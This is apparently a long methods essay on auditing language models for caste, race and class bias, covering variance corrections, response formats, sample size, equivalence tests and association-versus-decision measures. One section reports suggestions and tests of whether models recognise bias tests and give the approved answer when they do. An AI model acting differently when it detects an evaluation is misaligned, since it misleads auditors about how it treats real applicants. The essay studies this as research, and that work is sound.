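Any gap that remained after the third step would be an estimate of how much the employer marks one group down. In practice, researchers estimate everything at once with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows the spread to differ between groups.

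Neumark applied this method to the data of Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had used stronger and weaker résumés for other reasons. Better résumés had helped white names more than Black ones, which under this method implies a wider spread for Black applicants. The estimated spread was 1.15 to 1.37 times that for white applicants, depending on the specification. With the correction, the estimated part of the racial gap due to employers marking Black applicants down grew from 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6, which strengthens the case for discrimination in this dataset. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 4 points, and none of the differences in spread was statistically significant.

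The correction often weakens the evidence of discrimination instead. Neumark and Rich (2017), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the ten experiments they found with enough variation in applicant quality. The housing results held up, but just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the corrected estimates are less precise, so this does not prove that half of the original findings were wrong.

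The method's weak point is its assumption that employers value qualifications equally for both groups. If employers take a degree less seriously when an SC applicant holds it, qualifications will also have a smaller effect for SC applicants, and researchers using the method would mistake this discrimination for a wider spread. When résumés vary in several qualifications, researchers can partly test the assumption, because a difference in spread should shrink the effect of every qualification by the same proportion.

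### Does the objection apply to language models?

When an audit asks for scores, a wider spread in one group's scores does not usually create a gap between the groups' averages by itself, because an average does not depend on a pass mark. The main exception is when the scale is too short. If many applicants already get 5 out of 5, a group with more variable scores loses points at the bottom without gaining any at the top.

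The objection applies again when the model answers yes or no, or when the employer applies a cutoff to its scores. But an auditor who has the model's scores can observe much of what Neumark has to infer, including whether one group's results vary more and whether a qualification adds as many points under an SC surname as under an upper-caste one. *JobFair*, a framework for measuring gender bias in hiring by language models, separates "level bias", a difference in average outcomes, from "spread bias", a difference in variance.

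The spread of scores can differ between groups even if the model infers nothing about applicants' hidden qualities. The model may recognise only some of the SC surnames, which would make their scores vary more from name to name. Qualifications may also affect its scores more under one set of surnames, which would widen the gap between strong and weak applicants in that group.

It is debatable whether a gap caused only by a difference in spread counts as discrimination. Neumark treats it largely as a product of the experiment, because researchers give every applicant a similar résumé while real applicants vary widely. He also knows of no legal writing that treats assumptions about variance as discriminatory. His view seems too lenient for an audit meant to predict who gets an interview. If strong SC applicants pass less often than equally strong upper-caste applicants, they lose interviews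 whatever the cause, and an equal gain for weak SC applicants does not help them.

The practical solution is to test weak, borderline and strong résumés. An auditor can then see whether a gap changes direction across quality levels, avoid a sample in which nearly everyone passes or fails, and collect the data needed for a correction. Neumark and Rich note that the bias from unequal spreads would disappear if the fictitious applicants matched the range of people who really apply. This is hard to arrange in a field experiment but much easier with a model.

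### Does the format reverse the direction of bias?

Differences in format might explain why American audits of the same models disagree about which groups the models favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this with 600 requests for charitable help with medical bills, rent or education, using names to signal each claimant's race and gender. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among the claimants.

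When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 places behind, although the Hispanic result could be due to chance. Black claimants had no advantage or disadvantage. The effects were very small, and the direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants.

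Making the comparison less obvious had a larger effect. When the requests differed only in names associated with different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the requests also described different situations, the typical model split the money equally in only 2 percent of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may detect a bias test and give the approved response, but also considers that equal shares may simply be the right answer to equal requests. Part of the increase could be noise, because the averages include only the size of each model's gap, so random gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

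Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, where the model decides how urgently a patient needs care. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5) and three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). All the names were American. Each model rated single applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked applications in lists of four, with ties allowed.

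None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. They covered the three fields, three response formats and four group comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white applicants, and women against men). The main test measured whether the gap between Black and white applicants in hiring changed between ratings and rankings. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to +0.17, which is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one in charitable aid. Additional rankings later ruled out a penalty of that size for Black applicants in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

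Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by an average of 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine lists. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between demographic groups in the rankings. The data do not establish that order matters more than group, because the uncertainty range for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

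These results conflict with Lukk less than they may seem to. Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original aid requests on their five models and found differences in the same directions, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm the effects. The reversal may be specific to those materials, or it may depend on forcing models to rank applicants without ties, which the second study deliberately avoided. Running the same résumés with ties allowed and with ties forbidden would help separate these explanations.

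The format can also change which group ranks lowest without changing the broader pattern. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), an audit covering Singapore's ethnic groups, Indian applicants ranked lowest in direct comparisons, while Malay women ranked lowest when the models scored applicants and then shortlisted them.

### Ties and the recognition of tests

If a model ranks four identical résumés as tied under names of different races, it may have no racial preference, or it may have detected the test and suppressed a preference. To distinguish these cases, Vohra and Ravikiran added control lists in which all the names suggested the same race and gender, and the applicants differed only in having different hobbies or living in different but comparable neighbourhoods. The models tied every control list and every list in which race varied. They never tied a whole list when the résumés differed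 in quality.

Ties are therefore not specific to race. Lukk had argued that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, since models rarely split the money equally when claimants differed in the cause of their hardship. But the cause of hardship is a plausible reason to give more or less aid, while a hobby is irrelevant, as race should be, so the hobby comparison is the better control. It also shows that tied lists reveal little about bias, because the instructions allowed ties and the applications were the same.

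To check whether the models recognised the test, the researchers showed each model its earlier request in a new conversation and asked what the request was for. One version of the question was multiple choice, with a test of fairness or demographic bias among the options, and another was open-ended. The table shows how often the models described the request as a fairness or bias test.

| Request | Multiple choice | Own words |
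|---|---|---|
| Identical résumés, different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical résumés, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Résumés of different quality, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Résumés of different quality, same race | 74% | 5% |
| A single résumé | 50% | 0% |

The multiple-choice question greatly overstated how often models recognised a bias test. They chose the fairness answer for 74 percent of lists in which race did not vary, presumably because the question suggested it. In their own words, they almost never described a single application or a list of varied résumés as a bias test. They recognised nearly all the lists of identical résumés as tests and tied the résumés in every one, so the experiment cannot show whether recognition caused the ties.

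An auditor testing for caste bias should therefore put surnames such as Jha and Paswan on résumés of different quality, rather than list one résumé under four surnames. If the model tied the identical résumés, the auditor would learn little about how it ranks real applicants, whose résumés differ. The surnames should rotate across lists so that each appears equally often at each level of quality and in each position in the list. The auditor can then estimate the effect of the surname across all the lists, and no single list looks like a test.

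The finding of no racial gap also has limits. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 invented applications in each field and did not check how well the models inferred race from the names. They turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever possible, although many employers may leave it on. Results did not detectably differ when the models gave their decisions through software commands instead of text, which is some reassurance for firms that build models into automated systems.

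## Sample size, noise and what a null result shows

A score gap between two groups of surnames is evidence of caste discrimination only if it is larger than chance alone would produce. Because prompts cost little, an auditor can send thousands of them and average out the randomness in the model's answers. But the gap also depends on which surnames and résumés the auditor chose, and sending the same ones again doesn't average out that variation.

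### Why thousands of prompts can hold little information

Suppose an auditor tests five Scheduled Caste and five upper-caste surnames, sending each to the model 1,000 times for a total of 10,000 answers. The model has no caste bias, but its average score differs slightly from surname to surname, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each group. By chance, one group may contain more of the high-scoring surnames, and every repetition reproduces that imbalance.

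The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one:

standard error = √(2 × (s² / n + c² / (n × m)))

Here n is the number of surnames per group, m is the number of calls per surname, s is the standard deviation between surnames in the same group, and c is the standard deviation between repeated answers. More calls per surname shrink only the second term. The detection floor is about 2.8 standard errors, because a true gap of that size gives a statistically significant result in 80 percent of audits. The table shows the floor in points when s is 2 and c is 3:

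| Surnames per group | 10 calls each | 100 calls each | 1,000 calls each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.92 | 3.58 | 3.55 |
| 20 | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| 40 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.25 |

With 40 surnames per group and 10 calls each, the auditor makes 800 calls and can detect a gap of 1.4 points. With five surnames per group, the smallest detectable gap is still about 3.5 points after 10,000 calls, and further calls would barely reduce it. The actual limit is closer to 4 points, because the auditor also has to estimate the spread between surnames from only ten of them.

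The effective sample size is another way to express this. It is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. In the example, the 5,000 answers for each group are about as informative as 16 answers that each used a different surname. An auditor who treated all 10,000 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.07 points instead of 1.27. If the model had no caste gap, about nine in ten such audits would still report a significant one.

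*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes the same mistake in psychological research on language models, where an analyst treats 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants. Psychologists know a version of it from experiments in which many people respond to the same few photographs of Black and white faces. According to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), researchers seldom account for their choice of pictures. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) points out that if they ignore it, the false-positive rate can approach 100 percent as they add participants. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that if they account for it, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a maximum that depends on the pictures. In a surname audit, the calls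 correspond to the participants and the surnames to the pictures.

A spread of 2 points is plausible for a biased model that identifies the caste of only some surnames. In the earlier example, the model deducts 5 points from names it classifies as SC, which it does for 60 percent of SC surnames and 10 percent of control surnames. Its scores vary by about 2.4 points between SC surnames and 1.5 between control surnames, or roughly 2 overall. The average gap between the groups is 2.5 points. An audit with five surnames per group would miss this gap about half the time, and one with 40 would almost always find it.

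American names seem to vary less. In the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, contact rates did not differ detectably between first names of the same race and gender, or between surnames of the same race. In their language-model audit, Vohra and Ravikiran estimated that the standard deviation between name pairs was only 0.004 standard deviations. These results may not carry over to India, where caste is much easier to recognise from some surnames than from others.

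Long name lists are practical. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an American résumé audit, uses 40 first names for each of eight groups. Finding 40 well-recognised SC surnames from one state is harder, so an Indian auditor may have to accept a higher floor or combine surnames from several states.

### Random effects for names and résumés

The usual way to account for the choice of names is a regression with random effects:

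score = average + group gap + résumé effect + surname effect + remaining noise

Treating the surname effect as random treats the chosen surnames as a sample from a larger set that the auditor could have used. The auditor does not need to have drawn them at random. The regression estimates how much results vary between surnames and increases the uncertainty about the group gap accordingly. An auditor needs this adjustment to make a claim about SC applicants in general, but not to describe how the model treats these ten surnames.

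A simpler method gives nearly the same answer. The auditor averages the scores for each surname, which leaves ten averages in the example, and compares the five from one group with the five from the other. To see how large a gap chance produces, the auditor can recalculate the gap for each of the 252 ways to assign the ten surnames to the two groups, five in each. If the real gap is among the largest, chance is an unlikely explanation.

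Differences in quality between résumés cancel out when every résumé appears under both groups of names. But the caste gap itself may vary between résumés, for example if the model penalises SC applicants for sales jobs but not for engineering jobs. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points across résumés and the auditor uses only 12 of them, the floor with 40 surnames per group rises from 1.25 to about 2 points. Adding surnames or calls cannot remove the part of the floor that comes from this variation.

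Gao and colleagues audited yes-or-no hiring decisions using four pairs of applicants for each job posting. They estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole postings instead of single pairs, because answers for the same job tend to resemble one another.

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem either. In some of the tests by Morla and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave almost the same answer every time, so even a tiny gap looked very large compared with the variation between repeated calls. That comparison shows that the model responded consistently to those names, but not that it treats the groups differently.

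### No significant gap and a small gap

An audit may find no significant caste gap because the model is unbiased or because the audit was too small to detect the bias. Rao and colleagues, for instance, found no significant effect of caste on GPT-4o's scores for Indian interview transcripts. This result is more reassuring the smaller the gap their data could rule out.

An equivalence test addresses this directly. Before collecting data, the auditor sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and afterwards checks whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside it. The interval is 90 percent because the test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each direction. The table shows four possible results with a margin of 2 points and the standard errors from the surname example:

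| Surnames per group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | −1.7 to 2.5 | Undecided |
| 40 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.1 | Small, possibly zero |
| 40 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.9 | Real but small |
| 40 | 3.0 | 2.3 to 3.7 | Real and larger than the margin |

The first two audits measure the same gap, and neither is significant, but only the second shows that the gap is small.

Vohra and Ravikiran used this test in their audit of American names. For rankings, they set the margin at 0.067 places, the largest racial gap in the rankings from Lukk's charitable-aid study. Their first 150 hiring lists were too few to exclude a gap of that size between Black and white applicants. They then added 600 lists and measured a gap of 0.008 places in favour of Black applicants. The 90 percent interval ran from about −0.036 to +0.052, which excluded any gap larger than 0.052 places in either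 direction.

In lending, the detection floor for rankings was 0.132 places, about twice the margin. The standard error was 0.047, so even with a measured gap of zero, the 90 percent interval would have extended 0.077 places on each side, which is beyond the margin. The test therefore could not have shown that the gap was within the margin, and a penalty of 0.067 places remains possible. Rankings in medical triage were less precise, with a detection floor of 0.232 places.

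The hiring result has two weaknesses. The researchers decided to add lists after seeing the first estimate, although they had already fixed the margin. They also calculated the uncertainty from differences between lists, not between names, and each racial group had only ten names. The result is therefore strongest for those names. Leaving out any one of the 40 name pairs changed the main estimates by at most 0.02 standard deviations, which suggests that other names of the same kind would give similar results.

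The 0.047-point advantage for Black names in the hiring ratings may be real, but it is small. Taken alone, it differs significantly from zero, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. It also passes the equivalence test, because the test's upper bound of 0.084 points is below the 0.090 margin.

The margin defines what counts as a "small" gap, so an auditor of caste bias should base it on something an employer would recognise, such as the effect of removing one required skill. But if many applicants score close to a cutoff, even a gap within the margin could affect whether a good number of them get interviews.

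### Planted gaps

An auditor can also test the method itself by adding a known gap to the results and checking whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings:

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted gaps, but the analysis reliably distinguished only the two larger gaps from zero. The gaps in dispute between their audit and Lukk's are well below 0.25, so the equivalence test is the stronger evidence. Planting a gap also tests only the statistical analysis. If the model does not associate the surnames with SC status, the analysis will still recover a planted gap, but the audit will miss any bias the model would show towards applicants clearly identified as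 SC.

### When the groups get different résumés

More data reduce random error, but they make a systematic error look more certain. Vohra and Ravikiran found a systematic error in their side test of reworded instructions, where their program had assigned names in a way that tied race to particular résumés. An apparent penalty of 0.32 points for Black names fell to 0.01 once they compared the groups on the same résumés.

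In a smaller example, an auditor has four résumés and a list of ten surnames that alternates between upper-caste and SC. The program goes through both lists in step and restarts each one when it runs out. Résumé 1 gets surnames 1, 5, 9, 3 and 7, which are all upper-caste, and résumé 2 gets only SC surnames, because four and ten have a common factor of two. The assignment looks mixed, and both groups appear equally often, but they never appear on the same résumé.

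In the side test, under the original instructions, résumés with Black names averaged 2.96 points and those with white names averaged 3.39. In the main experiment, both groups averaged 3.18. The apparent penalty had a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.42, so a reader would have taken it as clear evidence that rewording a prompt can make a model score Black applicants lower. The researchers later repeated the test with equal numbers of Black and white names on every résumé and found that the rewording had practically no effect.

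This error is easy to make when an auditor saves money by testing only some combinations of résumé and group, but it is also easy to check for. The auditor takes each résumé's average score from a run in which it is paired with every group, then compares these averages across the sets of résumés that the groups received. If the averages differ, the groups' scores will differ even if the names have no effect.

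### Testing many comparisons

Caste audits can involve several models, jobs, response formats and groups, so the number of comparisons grows quickly. At the usual 5 percent level, 36 independent comparisons would give at least one significant result 84 percent of the time even if no gap existed. Lin warns that easily generated model data make this worse, because a researcher can try dozens of prompts and temperatures and report only the combination that gave the desired result.

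The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which several of these audits use, limits the expected share of false findings among the results a study reports. It ranks the p-values and applies stricter thresholds to the smaller ones. With 36 comparisons, if only one result passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0014. In Vohra and Ravikiran's lending ratings, Black names had an advantage of 0.045 points with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which corresponds to a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003. This would have been a clear result in a study with one comparison, but it was not significant after the correction. The advantage may still be real, since any correction that prevents false findings also discards some true ones.

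The number of significant results depends on which comparisons the researchers count. Morla and colleagues report four under the rule they adopted, six under the wording of their original plan and three under a stricter method, so readers can judge how firm the findings are.

They also found an error in an earlier draft of their paper. They had inferred substantial bias because the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two repeated calls. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected ratio without any bias is 1.5 for three groups, 2.25 for six and 2.73 for ten. A caste audit that compares Brahmins, OBCs, SCs, STs, Muslims and Christians and reports the widest gap therefore needs a placebo comparison that also has six groups.

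### Combined identities

The number of comparisons grows fastest when auditors look at combinations of characteristics, such as Muslim women or poor Dalits. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Hyderabad, examined how to tell whether a model treats such a combination differently from what would be expected from how it treats each characteristic separately.

The researchers wrote 10,000 personas (descriptions of invented Indians) that varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Each persona described a person in an everyday scene, such as a crowd waiting for a ferry, and explicitly stated all six attributes. They then asked models to fill in 82 questionnaire items about each person's personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. They tested 738 pairs of attributes.

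Earlier audits commonly flag a combination when the model's answers for it lie further from a reference point than they do for either attribute alone. The study's example shows why this is a poor criterion. Suppose a model attributes 3 more points of anxiety to a woman than to a man, and 4 more points of depression to a Muslim than to a Hindu. If the two effects simply add up, a Muslim woman gets both, and her distance from a Hindu man is

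√(3² + 4²) = 5

This is more than 3 or 4, so the common criterion flags Muslim women, even though the model shows no bias against them beyond its separate biases against women and against Muslims.

Rahul and colleagues instead use an additive baseline, a regression in which each attribute has its own effect and combinations have no extra effect. For the Muslim woman, the baseline predicts 3 more points of anxiety and 4 more of depression, and they measure how far the language model's answers are from that prediction. In the example, the distance is zero. If the language model had given her another 1.5 points of anxiety, the distance would be 1.5. That would be an interaction, an effect of the combination beyond the sum of the separate effects.

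To compare the two methods, the researchers built datasets from real model answers, keeping the effect of each attribute but removing all interactions, so any combination a method flagged was a false alarm. On average, the common criterion flagged 66.1 of the 738 combinations per dataset, and the additive baseline flagged 0.09. Most of the common criterion's false alarms came from its test of chance, which checks whether identity matters at all. With a better test, they nearly disappeared, but the criterion then detected only 32 percent of the interactions the researchers had planted, compared with 84 percent for the additive baseline.

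The additive baseline is less reliable when answers are whole numbers, as they are in many hiring audits. Suppose a model's underlying score for an applicant is 2.2, and each of two attributes adds 0.2. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. Rounding has created an interaction that was not in the underlying scores. The additive method produced at least one false alarm in 20 percent of datasets with rounded answers, even after the researchers excluded combinations that rounding had clearly shifted.

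On the models' real answers, the method flagged an average of 22 combinations in each of 13 open models. The largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. Few involved caste, but the 10,000 personas included too few people of each caste in each class to test this properly. The researchers therefore made four versions of the same persona, and calculated

interaction = (poor Dalit − rich Dalit) − (poor Brahmin − rich Brahmin)

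In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction between caste and class was larger than the interaction between a small step in age and a small step in class, which were expected to be nearly unrelated. The typical model rated a poor Dalit as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than the separate effects of caste and class would predict. The direction of the results for anxiety and depression varied between models.

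This is good evidence that the effect of caste in these models depends on class. It does not show that the models would reject poor Dalits more often, because they described people's traits and made no decisions about them. A positive interaction also does not mean a favourable overall rating. If being Dalit and being poor each lowered the conscientiousness score by 1 point, and both together lowered it by 1.5, the interaction would be +0.5, but the poor Dalit would still have the lowest score. The personas also stated caste explicitly, so we cannot tell from this result what the models would infer from a surname.

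A hiring audit could use the same four-way design, with upper-caste and SC surnames on résumés that suggest a rich or a poor background, and measure who gets an interview. Each surname can appear with both backgrounds, so differences between surnames largely cancel out when the auditor compares the caste gap between backgrounds. They don't cancel out in a comparison between regions, because northern and southern applicants need different surnames. If an auditor splits 40 surnames per caste equally between North and South, the floor for the average caste gap stays at 1.25 points, but the floor for the difference between the northern and southern caste gaps is 2.5 points.

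## Stereotypes a model holds and decisions it makes

A model may associate Dalits with cleaning sewers and still give a Dalit engineer's résumé the same score as a Brahmin's. Much of the published evidence of caste bias in language models comes from tests of such associations, which do not show directly what would happen to a job applicant. The word "bias" can mean at least three things here, and an auditor can measure each of them with the same two surnames:

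| What the auditor measures | Example request | Result that counts as bias |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Divide 100 points between manual and professional work for a person named Paswan | More points for manual work than a person named Jha gets |
| Willingness to state it | Name Paswan's likely occupation, or answer "cannot tell" | A stereotyped occupation |
| Decision effect | Score Paswan's résumé from 0 to 100 | A lower score than the same résumé gets under Jha |

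The first two can also give different results. A model may decline to name Paswan's occupation but show a strong association when it has to divide the points.

### How the Indian tests measure associations

An early Indian test came from Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues (2024), in *INDIAN-BHED*, who released a first version in 2023. It consists of 229 English examples, 106 about caste and 123 about religion. Each has a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version, such as "The respected man is" followed by "Brahmin" or "Dalit". The researchers compared how probable a model found the two versions. Since one group's name may simply be more common in the training text, they subtracted its probability without any context:

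adjusted score = ln P(whole sentence) − ln P(group word)

For the sentence about the respected man, LLaMA-2's adjusted score was 4.34 higher with "Brahmin", which means that version was about 77 times as likely (e^4.34) after the adjustment. A model's bias score is the share of examples in which it favors the stereotype, so 50 percent means no overall leaning. GPT-3.5's probabilities were not available, so the researchers had it choose between the two words three times and took the majority answer.

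GPT-3.5 chose the stereotype in 79.5 percent of the caste examples. The average across ten models was 61 percent for caste and 66 percent for religion, compared with 59 percent for gender and 55 percent for race in an American test. With only 106 caste examples, a model with no bias could easily score between 40 and 60 percent by chance, and half of the ten models scored in that range.

All of those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *OpenAI is huge in India* (Christopher, 2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation, found that GPT-5 chose the stereotypical answer 76 percent of the time. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) reports, for example, that ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin" when asked who is clever.

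The second answer is stronger evidence of prejudice than the first. Caste still pushes many Dalits into sanitation work, so the first answer could be a crude description of Indian society, but the second can't be explained that way. A percentage that counts both answers equally also hides how strong each preference is, because a model that very slightly favours the stereotype gets the same score as one that rates it 77 times as likely.

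Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues (2025), in *DECASTE*, used surnames instead of caste labels. They gave nine models two personal names and a shuffled list of words that stereotypes link to one caste or the other, and told the models to assign each word to one of the two people. Scores range from −1 (every word goes against the stereotype) to 1 (every word follows it). When one name came from an upper varna and the other from the Shudras or Dalits, GPT-4o scored 0.72, which means about 86 percent of the words followed the stereotype if the scale is linear. It scored 0.36 when both names came from upper varnas.

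In a second test, the researchers named the castes. The model had to invent, for example, an architect from each of two castes and then assign them two tasks, one stereotypical for each caste. GPT-4o scored 0.74. This looks more like a decision, since employers also assign work. But the researchers chose the tasks to fit the castes, so a model that treated the test as a matching puzzle would also score high.

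Two of the Llama-2 models refused to write the personas when the prompt named a caste. One of them, Llama-2-70b, had scored 0.62 with surnames, so it had evidently learned the association and avoided expressing it only when the prompt made the subject obvious.

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the characters' castes and religions with census figures. With a plain prompt, General castes were overrepresented by 54 percentage points in birth stories from Uttar Pradesh and by 34 points in those from Odisha, relative to their share of each state's population. Hindus were overrepresented in every state and for every ritual.

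Asking for "another" or "a different" story had uneven effects. Birth stories from Rajasthan went from having too many General-caste families to too few, while stories from Uttar Pradesh still had far too many. Seth and colleagues suggest a winner-take-all process, in which the model writes about the most likely kind of family nearly every time, so even a small majority in the training text leaves other families almost absent from the stories. Their test measures which families appear by default, not whether the model would rate a Dalit family lower than a Brahmin one.

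### Choosing between groups without evidence

Some tests ask the model to choose a person, which makes them more like hiring decisions. *FairI Tales* introduces one called INDIC-BIAS, which has 20,000 scenario templates and covers 85 Indian castes, religions, regions and tribes. In its judgment task, the model reads about two people from different groups and chooses one. In one scenario, a Dalit and a Brahmin sit on a company's budget committee, department heads complain that someone overlooked their requests, and the model must decide whose influence was probably responsible. Another scenario gives the model the role of a scholarship board member and has it complete a sentence by naming the finalist most likely to win for persistence.

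This task falls between testing an association and testing a decision. The model singles out one person for credit or blame, as a decision maker would. But unlike a model comparing résumés for a recruiter, it has no evidence about either person, so its answer can depend only on their groups, and the best response is to decline. Many scenarios also require the model to predict who is likely to win rather than choose who should. A model could predict that a board will favour a Brahmin without favouring Brahmins in its own decisions.

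The 14 models in the study differed greatly in how often they declined. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 90 percent of the favourable caste scenarios and 83 percent of the unfavourable ones, while a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters did so in only 14 and 11 percent. From the models' choices, the researchers ranked the groups separately for favourable and unfavourable scenarios and calculated

rank shift = rank in unfavourable scenarios − rank in favourable scenarios

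A caste that ranked third of 24 for blame and twentieth for credit would have a shift of 3 − 20 = −17, meaning that models pick it much more readily for blame than for credit. Dalits and Chamars had negative shifts on average, and Brahmins and Iyengars had positive ones. Biharis and Jharkhandis did badly among the regional groups.

The direction of these results is plausible, but ranks do not show how large the differences are. Castes with nearly equal chances of selection could still be many places apart. If a model declines nine times in ten, the ranking also depends on the few scenarios it answered. In a related task, models declined more often when the researchers added "None of the Above" to the options. A forced choice therefore partly measures how readily a model answers the question as posed.

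### The Chilean surname study

The most direct test of whether associations predict decisions comes from Chile, where some surnames are closely tied to a small elite. Abdullah X used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no particular status. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts, for 8,256 responses.

The study measured all three kinds of bias:

1. For association, the model saw a surname and had to divide exactly 100 probability points among universities of different prestige, and among types of secondary school. The score is the average number of points for the high-status options.
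2. For willingness to state the association, the model answered the same questions but could reply that a surname was not enough to go on.
3. For decisions, the model scored each of the study's 192 synthetic profiles without a name, with an elite surname and with a common one. Every profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main prompts stated how much weight each should have.

The table gives the differences between elite surnames and the others. The fourth column shows how often the model inferred status from an elite surname when it was free to decline. A positive decision effect means elite surnames scored higher than common ones.

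| Model | Association, elite − common | Association, elite − rare | Inferred status when free to decline | Decision effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | +61.9 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +49.9 | 100% | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | +43.3 | 75% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | +45.4 | 0% | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +39.3 | 0% | +0.031 |
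| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | +8.8 | 0% | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +10.5 | 5% | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | +7.9 | 0% | −0.034 |

Every model except GPT-5.4 Nano gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. All eight models also gave elite surnames more high-status points than rare surnames, which served as a control, so rarity alone cannot explain the association.

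GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.7 Max declined to infer status from any surname when they had that option, but both showed strong associations when they had to divide the points. An auditor who only asked these models what they inferred would have wrongly concluded that they did not associate the surnames with status.

The decision effects were close to zero, and five models passed the equivalence test at 0.10 standard deviations. The two GPT models failed because their estimates were too imprecise, and neither significantly favoured elite surnames. Llama 4 Maverick favoured them slightly, with an interval that just excluded zero. Claude Sonnet 5 had one of the strongest associations, but its 95 percent interval for the decision effect excluded an elite advantage of more than about half a point.

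Qwen 3.7 Max gave profiles with any surname lower scores than nameless profiles, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. If the study had compared elite surnames only with nameless profiles, the 2.7-point drop would have looked like a bias against the elite.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was only 0.20 (p = 0.63). With eight data points, this estimate is very imprecise, and its 95 percent interval of about −0.59 to +0.79 includes a strong relationship in either direction. The correlation also depends on the scale used. The 0.20 figure is based on raw score points, although scores from Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2 varied far less than those from the other models. Calculated from the standardised effects in the table, the correlation is −0.19.

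A finer comparison of ten surname pairs within each model gave a correlation of 0.07. Its 80 data points are not independent, because they come from only eight models. More fundamentally, if all the true decision effects are close to zero, the measured differences between them are mostly noise, and no association score could predict them.

The results for individual models are better evidence than the correlation. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 clearly associated the surnames with status but barely used them in their scores, which shows that a strong association need not change a decision. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), whom Abdullah X cites, compared hundreds of trained models and likewise found no reliable correlation between internal measures of bias and bias in applications.

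It is less certain how far the result extends to hiring. Recruiters rarely give a model four neat pieces of evidence and a formula for weighing them. Abdullah X tried a looser version without stated weights, and no difference between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But the profiles were still synthetic and still included the evidence. Abdullah X also planned repeated runs and an English version but cancelled them because the project had cost $7.10, above the $6.75 limit for going ahead. The surnames signalled class in Chile, so the study provides no direct evidence about caste.

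### Why caste mattered so much in matchmaking

The matchmaking audit by Naik and colleagues seems to show the opposite, since caste changed the ratings by several points out of ten. At least three differences between the two studies could explain this: the question they asked, whether they labelled caste explicitly, and how much relevant evidence the profile contained.

The question the models were asked is probably the most important. Naik and colleagues asked how a bride or groom of a given caste, from a traditional family, would see the match, not how good a person was. The next table gives GPT-5-nano's estimated ratings of how socially acceptable a woman would be as a match.

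| Man whose viewpoint the model takes | Brahmin woman | Dalit woman |
|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Dalit | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Average over men of all five castes | 7.4 | 7.3 |

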